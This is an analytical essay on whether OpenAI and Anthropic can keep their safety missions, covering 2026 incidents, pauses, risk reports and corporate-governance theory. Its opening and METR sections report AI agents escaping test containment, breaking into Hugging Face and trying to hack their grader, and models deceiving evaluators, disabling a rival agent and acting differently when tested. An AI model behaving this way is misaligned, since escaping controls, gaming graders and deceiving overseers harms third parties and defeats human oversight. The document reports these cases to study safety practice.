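In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the closed environment where they were taking a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI developers. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was developing, might also have Critical capability in cybersecurity.

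On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, models learn from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company also admitted that it had previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored all training in which models used tools.

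OpenAI now requires much more monitoring, which it estimates takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. It once promised the same percentage for superalignment, though of a different total. Monitoring can catch a misbehaving model, but OpenAI still needs research on how to train models that behave well.

OpenAI insisted that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But they came after the breach, and OpenAI's own tests suggest that earlier monitoring would have helped. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the incident with the new system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours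 before they breached Hugging Face.

A second escape followed on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a badly configured network service and reached the internet. The new monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also says that OpenAI's kill switch had failed. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

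On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. By 18 November OpenAI required a safety review at each stage, from research to staff use to public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also stopped giving models live internet access during frontier training and had held back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met the company's safety standards.

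These changes show that OpenAI learned from its accidents, although it had failed to prevent them. They are also the best evidence that OpenAI will accept delays for safety. They weaken Anthropic's February argument, because OpenAI paused important work on its own and is still one of the leading companies. But a two-week pause sets a company back far less than a six-month one, so OpenAI's experience doesn't show that a company could keep a promise to stop for as long as necessary and still compete.

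In August Anthropic claimed that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than a month later, Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He called on companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities and argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if they used it for alignment research.

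But Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The other steps would first require coordination with other companies and governments. Altman agreed with Amodei and promised the same access at OpenAI. Devor writes in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* that Altman had reportedly told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that competitors might not want to coordinate.

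In November Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This sounds stronger than anything left in the RSP, but he didn't specify what evidence would convince him or who else at Anthropic could decide to stop.

### What Anthropic has turned down

Anthropic has also made real sacrifices for safety. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. Thezvi explains in *Claude Mythos* that Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown security flaws in nearly all important software, including every major operating system and browser. Anthropic first gave the model only to selected partners so they could fix the flaws before attackers found them.

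Amodei told Calvin that releasing the model immediately would have made much more economic sense, and that Anthropic had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months. He also said that Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that they block some legitimate research, and that competitors use this against Anthropic when selling to biologists. Thezvi accepts that such decisions were costly but thinks that, in several cases, other considerations left Anthropic little choice. Anthropic would have had serious problems if its new model had helped criminals break into banks and hospitals. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic takes misuse seriously, but weak evidence that it would stop training, because withholding a model from customers doesn't slow the development of the next one.

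Anthropic took a larger risk in February 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law. Neither decision settled whether the government had acted lawfully. When Anthropic expanded an agreement with a civilian agency, Business Today was still referring to a Pentagon blacklist.

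Amodei regards the dispute as strong evidence that Anthropic is sincere, because its public stance could have seriously damaged the company. He is right that Anthropic risked more than its Pentagon contracts, and the refusal is evidence that it does not always give way to money or political pressure. But the refusal concerned how customers may use Claude, and Anthropic could keep those limits while developing more powerful models as fast as before.

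### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The risk reports that replaced the promise to pause let outsiders examine some of Anthropic's reasoning. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". @IT's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes some of the evidence. In controlled experiments, Claude Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work and shut down a competing AI agent.

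Anthropic also warned that its tests may be less reliable than they look. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, possibly more often than researchers can detect.

METR published a review of the report's section on misalignment on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

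The review shows that the new policy has some value, since Anthropic gave a critic access to confidential evidence and the critic published an unflattering opinion. But if the risk is low mainly because the models are still limited, it will rise as they improve, unless the safeguards improve at least as quickly. The old RSP would have required Anthropic to stop if the safeguards fell behind, and the new policy does not. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic would stop voluntarily, and some of the best evidence of how close it is to that decision is in the passages it withheld.

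## Is mission drift inevitable?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both weakened promises they once presented as safeguards, and both have blamed the cost of AI or the speed of their rivals. If these pressures would have led any company to do the same, it matters little who founded these two or how carefully their lawyers drafted the documents.

The argument that drift is inevitable has four premises. Building frontier AI takes vast amounts of capital. Investors get claims on the company in return for their money. Those claims eventually turn into control over its decisions. A laboratory that refuses the money falls behind and then has no influence over how others build AI. Founders who care about safety must therefore either compromise or become irrelevant.

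All four premises are partly true. But the argument fails if even a few laboratories can raise the money on terms that leave their priorities intact, or can serve their mission without being at the frontier. It also assumes that people under pressure to change their priorities will eventually do so. Sociologists have studied for more than a century whether this happens.

### Theories of how organisations lose their purpose

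In 1911 Robert Michels published a study of Germany's Social Democratic Party, which had set out to transform society. The party needed full-time officials, who depended on it for their salaries and standing. They came to treat its survival as the aim and avoided confrontations that might endanger it. In 1940 Robert Merton described a related process in bureaucracies, where staff are rewarded for following rules and come to care more about following them than about what the rules are for. Sociologists call this goal displacement. *Beyond shareholder value maximization* (2022) cites a similar warning from Philip Selznick, who wrote in 1957 that leaders must rise above a "cult of efficiency" for their organisation to fulfil its mission.

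Goal displacement can happen even without investors. A laboratory whose staff believe the world is safer with it at the frontier is especially vulnerable, because they can regard almost anything that helps the company as helping the mission. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* cites former Anthropic employees as saying that the prevailing view of existential risk there was difficult to contradict. This evidence is anecdotal, but people who agree strongly about their company's role are less likely to notice when its success has become the goal.

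Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's theory of resource dependence, set out in a 1978 book, explains organisations' behaviour by what they need from others. A supplier of something essential can influence an organisation's decisions without owning a share, provided the supplier is hard to replace. The organisation can protect itself by finding other suppliers. Microsoft's position in 2023 fits the theory very well, since OpenAI relied on its servers. Anthropic has had both Amazon and Google as investors and suppliers. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls this "a more complex version of the same problem", but on Pfeffer and Salancik's reasoning two competing suppliers should each have less power than a sole supplier would.

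In 1983, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field become alike. Laws and funders impose the same requirements on all of them, managers who are unsure what to do copy organisations that seem successful, and staff with similar training take the same ideas from one employer to the next. Most AI start-ups have a conventional corporate structure. In *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure*, Idris counted four nonprofits or benefit corporations among 96 American companies in a database of generative AI firms. But good practices can also spread in these ways, and Anthropic's founders were counting on this when they hoped for a race to the top.

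*The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) examines hybrid organisations, which pursue a social mission by selling things. Their directors must account for both social and financial performance to several groups that want different things. Investors can read a company's profit in its accounts every quarter, whereas nobody can measure how much safer Anthropic has made the world. Directors who care about both profit and safety will still hear about a missed sales target sooner than about a missed chance to reduce risk.

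The study distinguishes two types of hybrid. A differentiated hybrid keeps its social work apart from its commercial work, as TriplePundit explains, so managers may underfund the social work. An integrated hybrid pursues both goals through a single activity, in the definition Wolf and Mair (2019) use. Its managers can't simply cut the social work, but they can change the activity until it mainly serves paying customers. OpenAI now has features of both types, because its Foundation gives grants while its company says building AI is itself the mission.

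Researchers who study hybrids generally treat drift as a risk that managers can reduce. ERNOP (2023), a European network for research on philanthropy, summarises a study that found conflicts between financial and social goals are worse in places strongly attached to economic liberalism. Clear goals of both kinds, a board that cares about both, and pay that depends on both can help. The United States is about as hard a place as any for such a company, but if management makes a difference, drift isn't inevitable.

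### The need for capital and the terms investors get

The first premise is the best supported, since within two years OpenAI needed more money than its donors could provide. In 2024 it lost $1.34 for every dollar of revenue, according to PitchBook figures that Lévesque cites, and it needed outside money to cover the loss.

Customers can increasingly do so. Lévesque also cites Anthropic's prospectus, which shows an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The loss was less than 4% of revenue, so Anthropic could nearly have paid for its operations without new investors, but not for its expansion. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that spending on infrastructure would probably keep the company from staying profitable after its first profitable quarter.

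Customers don't get votes, but a company's need for revenue from them can change its position even when no investor has the power to order it. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI spent two years insisting that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI, and then announced personalised advertisements in January 2026. He sees little reason in history to expect corporate ethics to survive quarterly earnings reports.

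The second premise, that capital comes with claims, is true of nearly all funding large enough to matter, but those claims vary a great deal. OpenAI's first investors accepted a cap on their profits, its 2024 investors could demand the cap's removal, and Anthropic's founders kept control of most votes when the company went public in 2026. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) is therefore too sweeping when it concludes that once researchers accept corporate money with conditions attached, their ability to follow scientific ethics "diminishes and perhaps vanishes".

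Investors' terms therefore depend on who needs whom more, and don't simply get tougher as a company grows. Stock exchanges have also made large companies less dependent on investors' approval. Whitehead explains in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that Nasdaq now lets very large newcomers into its main index after 15 trading days instead of three months. Funds that track the index must buy the shares almost immediately, whatever their managers think of how the company is run.

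### How claims turn into control

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explain how investors who care about society can still push a company into harming it. They imagine a company that avoids a profitable but harmful practice. A bidder who plans to start the practice offers to buy the company and pay shareholders more than the current price.

Suppose the bidder offers a shareholder an extra $2 for each of her 100 shares, or $200 in all. She would give up $5,000 to prevent the harm, but if her shares have only a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, selling has an expected moral cost of five cents. So she sells, and so does everyone who reasons as she does. Directors who foresee this will adopt the harmful practice themselves, so that nobody can profit from buying the company to do it. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what Hart and Zingales call "amoral drift",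 in which a company can abandon its principles even though most of its owners share them.

Their account doesn't fit OpenAI or Anthropic well. OpenAI isn't listed, and no bidder can take over Anthropic while the founders hold their special share. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, which the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, argues that both companies defended themselves against the wrong people. It draws on corporate-law theory and press reports about the events of 2023. It argues that the main threat comes from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers whom the company can't do without and who stand to gain enormously if its value rises. Engineers and cloud providers can bring the company to a halt over a decision they dislike, whereas shareholders can sell their shares.

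Shares give such people a financial interest in profit. The sale of employees' shares went ahead after Altman's return, at a price that valued OpenAI at nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Employees paid only a salary usually prefer a stable employer, but shares let them benefit if a risky strategy succeeds. OpenAI and Anthropic can hardly avoid paying in shares, because young companies don't have enough cash to compete for scarce researchers.

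This explains the board's defeat in 2023 better than an account based on shareholders does. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* similarly concludes from Microsoft's position that control and ownership need not go together. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) goes further, calling the outcome "a victory of the capitalists over the catastrophists", to the extent that the dispute was about existential risk. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* says that its reconstruction is partly speculation, and money was not the staff's only reason to want Altman back.

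Employees do not always push towards profit, either. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Sharma and Monalisa's *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* reports that researchers still at Anthropic publicly repeated some of his concerns. Employees who can halt a company to protect their shares could do the same for safety, though nobody has yet used a threat to leave together to stop a dangerous project.

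Investors also had a more direct check on Anthropic before its listing. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, found a clause in the company's charter that could require certain board decisions to have the agreement of either a director elected by investors or at least 61% of the directors. The trust could elect only four of the seven directors, or 57%, so its directors could not meet that threshold alone. Because the agreement listing these decisions was confidential, outsiders couldn't tell whether the clause covered trivial matters or everything important. Fried and Reiter also count Daniela Amodei as one of the trust's four directors.

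Founders have financial interests of their own. NDTV's columnist compares Anthropic, whose seven founders each own a fortune in its stock, with Facebook after it went public in 2012. Mark Zuckerberg kept citing the mission of connecting people while the company changed its news feed in ways that promoted divisive and sensational posts. He had voting control, so shareholders could not have forced him to make those changes. If the columnist is right about what happened, founders can keep control of a company and still let it drift from its mission.

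The third premise is therefore too simple. Investors don't always gain control, and a company can drift even when they don't. Suppliers, staff and founders can also have a strong interest in growth and the means to insist on it.

### Comparing Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Lévesque compared the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct and concluded that financial interest prevails whatever a company's legal structure. In *Coming Soon* (2026), an announcement of the study, she adds that going public will further weaken the companies' incentive to put mission above profit.

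Google's conduct gives some idea of how a leading AI company behaves without any special protection for its mission. If OpenAI and Anthropic behave similarly, that would suggest their structures have achieved little, although all three companies compete in the same market for the same chips and researchers, and three cases are too few to separate the effects of structure from those of competition. The comparison is good evidence that no existing structure reliably protects a mission, but not that every possible structure would fail or that conflicts settled in favour of profit could only have been settled that way.

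The Pentagon dispute of February 2026 is an exception to the pattern. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt discusses it in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (abstract on LexBlog). OpenAI, which had the most elaborate protection for its mission, did not visibly resist the government's demands, while Anthropic, which had weaker formal protection, refused them at great commercial risk. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leader rather than to corporate form. A single dispute can't prove this, especially since the two companies had different relations with the government, but Anthropic's refusal is hard to reconcile with the idea that financial pressure always overrides a company's mission.

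Gadinis (2026) argues more generally that the leading laboratories' legal structures leave discretion with people committed to a mission but don't determine how they use it. These structures therefore neither guarantee good conduct nor make bad conduct inevitable. They leave the public dependent on the character of a few people, whose successors may be different.

### Whether careful laboratories lose their influence

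Fried and Reiter support the fourth premise by arguing that restraint at one or two companies will do society little good, because competitors will rush to take up the profitable projects those companies abandon. A careful company's own engineers may also take a project elsewhere. Sharma and Monalisa describe the result as a race that is irresponsible as a whole, even though each company in it can consider itself responsible.

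A leading company can show some restraint and stay competitive. Anthropic withheld its Mythos-class models from general release for several months and defied the Pentagon, yet its stock market listing later that year was the largest in history. OpenAI twice paused important training in 2026 and is still at the frontier. These examples rule out the strongest version of the premise, that any significant sacrifice would be fatal, but we can't infer from them what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

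A laboratory that fell behind could also keep some influence. METR doesn't sell frontier models, but in its review of Anthropic's risk report, it disclosed things that the company had not. A laboratory with last year's models could still study many dangers and publish what it found. Anthropic's leaders may be right that they have more influence at the front, but the premise requires the much stronger claim that a laboratory away from the front would have almost none.

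How much a careful company loses also depends on what its competitors are allowed to do. If every company had to meet the same safety standard, none would fall behind by meeting it, at least within the countries that enforced it. The fourth premise therefore depends on the current rules, which governments can change.

### Companies that have kept a purpose

People who think mission drift is avoidable often point to companies that charities and trusts have controlled for decades. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, Hwang and Lund (2025) argue that existing theories can't explain why such businesses do so well without shareholder control, and offer an explanation based on organisational purpose. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), lists Patagonia, Novo Nordisk, IKEA and Carlsberg alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison is encouraging,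 but these companies differ in important ways.

| Company | Who controls it | Outside investors | Purpose and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that elects most directors | Yes | Profits pay for the purpose |
| Hershey | A trust that supports a school | Yes | Profits pay for the purpose |
| Patagonia | A trust with all the votes | No | May conflict, but no investors can object |
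| Bosch | A trust with 93% of the votes | No | May conflict, but no investors can object |
| Ben & Jerry's, 2000 to 2025 | Unilever, with a separate board for the social mission | Yes, through Unilever | Can conflict sharply |

The best evidence comes from Denmark, where foundations control many large companies. Steen Thomsen and colleagues reported in 2018 that these companies survived longer than others, replaced their managers less often and borrowed less. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds that research generally shows they are reasonably profitable too. They may do best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the managers but still think of themselves as the company's owners. They may also survive longer partly because founders are more likely to give a foundation a successful company than a failing one.

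These companies show that an owner with no personal financial stake can govern a large business for generations, but they provide less evidence about whether such an owner will give up profits. In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg distinguish between charities that control a business so that it follows their mission and those that mainly want the income. *Is It Really About Purpose?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) puts Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg in the income group. When Novo Nordisk sells more medicine, its foundation has more to spend on research, and the other investors also gain. The Hershey trustees would breach their duty to the school if they chose directors who put other aims ahead of profit.

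OpenAI's charity is supposed to restrain the company, but it could come to resemble these foundations. Fried and Reiter think its directors may be less willing to sacrifice profit because they can give money to causes they favour. In 20 years the Foundation could be a generous and well-run charity that never stops a product. Most people would probably call it a success, although it would have given up its original purpose.

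Patagonia, which makes outdoor clothing, went further than most companies in protecting a social purpose. In 2022 its owners, the Chouinard family, gave all the voting shares to a trust and all the others to a nonprofit. They could do this because the company had no outside investors and funded itself. Bosch, the German engineering group, shows that a company with a similar structure can be very large. A charitable foundation holds about 94% of its shares, and a separate trust holds most of the votes. But Patagonia's arrangement is only four years old, and neither company has had to raise tens of billions of dollars in a few months to keep up with its rivals.

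A frontier laboratory might eventually finance itself in the same way. If Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its spending, it could buy back shares and depend less on investors. Like its rivals, it currently spends its growing revenue on more computing power, which keeps postponing any chance of independence.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, is a closer parallel to the conflict inside an AI company. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded it in Vermont in 1978 and kept voting control after it went public in 1984, but that control ended when the company was sold to Unilever, the consumer goods group, in 2000.

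The sale agreement, which van den Hoek (2025) calls unique from the outset, gave Ben & Jerry's a board whose independent directors would choose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the company's social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever controlled operations and finance. For about two decades, they and Unilever settled their disputes in private.

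In July 2021 the board decided, over Unilever's objections, to announce that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever went to court. In 2022 Unilever let the Israeli company keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors thought these sales violated the company's social mission, but their decision had helped make the sales permanent.

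Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because directors meant to protect a mission both harmed investors and got the opposite of what they wanted. They think the same happened at OpenAI in 2023, when Altman returned and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left. They know of only three companies that have let self-appointed guardians overrule investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The first two have had public breakdowns. They think the stockholders' power to change Anthropic's trust makes a breakdown much less likely there, but also weakens the trustees.

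The article is a useful correction to the common fear that mission-minded directors will always give in. The Ben & Jerry's board acted on its view of the mission rather than drifting towards profit, but it lost because Unilever controlled the business. OpenAI's board was in much the same position, because the company depended on its staff and Microsoft.

Two failures don't establish a rule, and Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes he discusses. He and Reiter also note that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the fight, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. But the ice cream dispute can't explain the whole loss, because Unilever had also alarmed investors with a failed £50 billion attempt to buy a health-products business from GlaxoSmithKline in January 2022.

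The argument about AI starts with companies needing vast amounts of new capital, but Ben & Jerry's didn't. Its board lost because it had authority over the mission but didn't control the business. So making AI cheaper to develop would not remove the whole problem.

### Laboratories founded in protest

OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. Musk, who had left OpenAI, created xAI in 2023. The Future of Life Institute (2026) records that xAI became a benefit corporation soon after incorporating in Nevada, with the purpose of having a positive effect on society and the environment. CNBC later reported that xAI had given up that status, and with it the legal commitment to a public benefit, by May 2024. Around that time, Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its charitable purpose. xAI has since merged with SpaceX.

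Sutskever made the most direct attempt to avoid commercial pressure. He left OpenAI in May 2024, and the next month he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, so that product deadlines and competition for customers wouldn't distract them. This plan removed one source of pressure but left the company dependent on investors for all its funding. It raised $1 billion in September 2024, and by April 2025 investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion. Alphabet and Nvidia, two of the most important suppliers of AI chips, had reportedly invested.

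By November 2025 Sutskever was less firm about his plan. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company might release something earlier if superintelligence took a long time to build, and that people might benefit from seeing powerful AI in use. This could be the start of mission drift, or he may have realised that gradual release was safer. A company with no product can avoid trade-offs between safety and sales for a while, so its early years are a poor test of what it will do once its investors want a return.

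*Pathways to AGI* concludes from Anthropic's history that diagnosing another laboratory's compromises is easier than sustaining an alternative. The pattern supports this, since each group of founders thought the previous company had gone wrong largely because of who ran it, and each then needed much the same money, chips and staff. Replacing the people in charge helped less than it should have if they had been the whole problem.

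But four laboratories are weak evidence for a general law. They aren't independent cases, because Musk and Sutskever each helped found two of them, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. All four aimed for the frontier, so they don't show what happens to laboratories with other aims. Critics also notice the companies that became rich and compromised their principles, and rarely discuss small research groups that kept theirs. Christiano, for example, left OpenAI to set up a nonprofit research organisation, and critics don't cite it as an example of drift.

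### What might keep a mission in place

Most proposed remedies deal with one of the four premises and leave the others alone.

The attorneys general are the main outside enforcers of OpenAI's mission, though Jones, in *Enterprise Foundations*, suggests that the American tax authorities might also be able to act. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the will, resources or political strength to use their powers effectively. Those powers also depend on there being a charity, and Anthropic has never had one above it. Goldblatt adds that OpenAI's structure responds to the wrong events, because commercial pressure can build up for years without producing a decision that requires anyone's approval. A state official can stop a sale of the company much more easily than a gradual change in how it uses its staff.

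Independent directors can watch for gradual changes if they have enough knowledge and time. Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose that the law require AI start-ups to have a board committee on security and safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both have one already, but a legal requirement would prevent them from abolishing it and would cover their competitors. Directors could use the committee to demand information, but they would still face the kind of pressure from staff, founders and suppliers that defeated OpenAI's board. Anthropic's trustees also serve one-year terms, which *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests may keep them from developing the attachment that makes Danish foundations good owners.

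The Harvard article therefore also suggests changing what employees and lenders gain from risk. A company could give staff more shares if it met safety goals over three years, and fewer if it had accidents. It could take loans that it would not have to repay if it kept its social commitments, or issue low-interest debt that would turn into shares if it abandoned them, reducing other shareholders' stakes. Under each of these arrangements, drift would cost money to the people most likely to push for it.

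However, somebody would have to measure safety, and employees would have a reason to hide accidents that would reduce their pay. Some dangers might appear long after the three years ended. The loans would also have to be enormous, because forgiving a $1 billion debt would hardly influence a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Few lenders would accept such terms at that scale.

The public can seldom see how a company settles conflicts between safety and revenue, and outside audits would help with this. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and decided what the public could read, whereas an auditor with a legal right of access would be harder to mislead or exclude. But auditors can only report what they find, so someone else must have the power to act on it.

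Public companies must also give investors accurate information. Lévesque expects securities law and shareholder activism to create new ways to hold listed AI companies to their commitments. If a company tells investors that it follows a safety policy but secretly ignores it, the investors may be able to sue. This could make companies more honest or lead them to promise less. Anthropic has already warned investors that it may not achieve its public purpose.

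Of these remedies, only regulation can directly change the fourth premise, because it can bind a careful company's rivals too. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, considers outside regulation essential to balancing AI's benefits and risks, and warns against letting corporations undermine it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* similarly concludes that if citizens think AI seriously threatens society, they should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

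The companies have also asked for rules, but *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found many proposals without clear rules. Meanwhile, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leading companies are creating a national structure to govern themselves. Amodei has asked the US government to relax competition law so that companies can cooperate on safety. Without such a change, an agreement among competitors to slow down might be illegal.

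Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, thinks this request should worry people. He accepts that the risks are real but wants the public and governments to lead, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). Gomez competes with the companies he criticises, and an agreement among them could easily hurt Cohere, but his objection is still a good one. Companies that may agree on when to slow down could also agree on terms that keep smaller rivals out, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which they were doing.

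A government could reduce this danger by setting the standard itself and having independent inspectors check compliance. It would need expertise that is now concentrated in the companies, it would have to deal with laboratories in other countries, and it might weaken the rules under pressure, just as a company's board might. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they are open to slowing down if their competitors do, and a legal standard that bound everyone would at least test their main excuse, because they could no longer blame their competitors for refusing.
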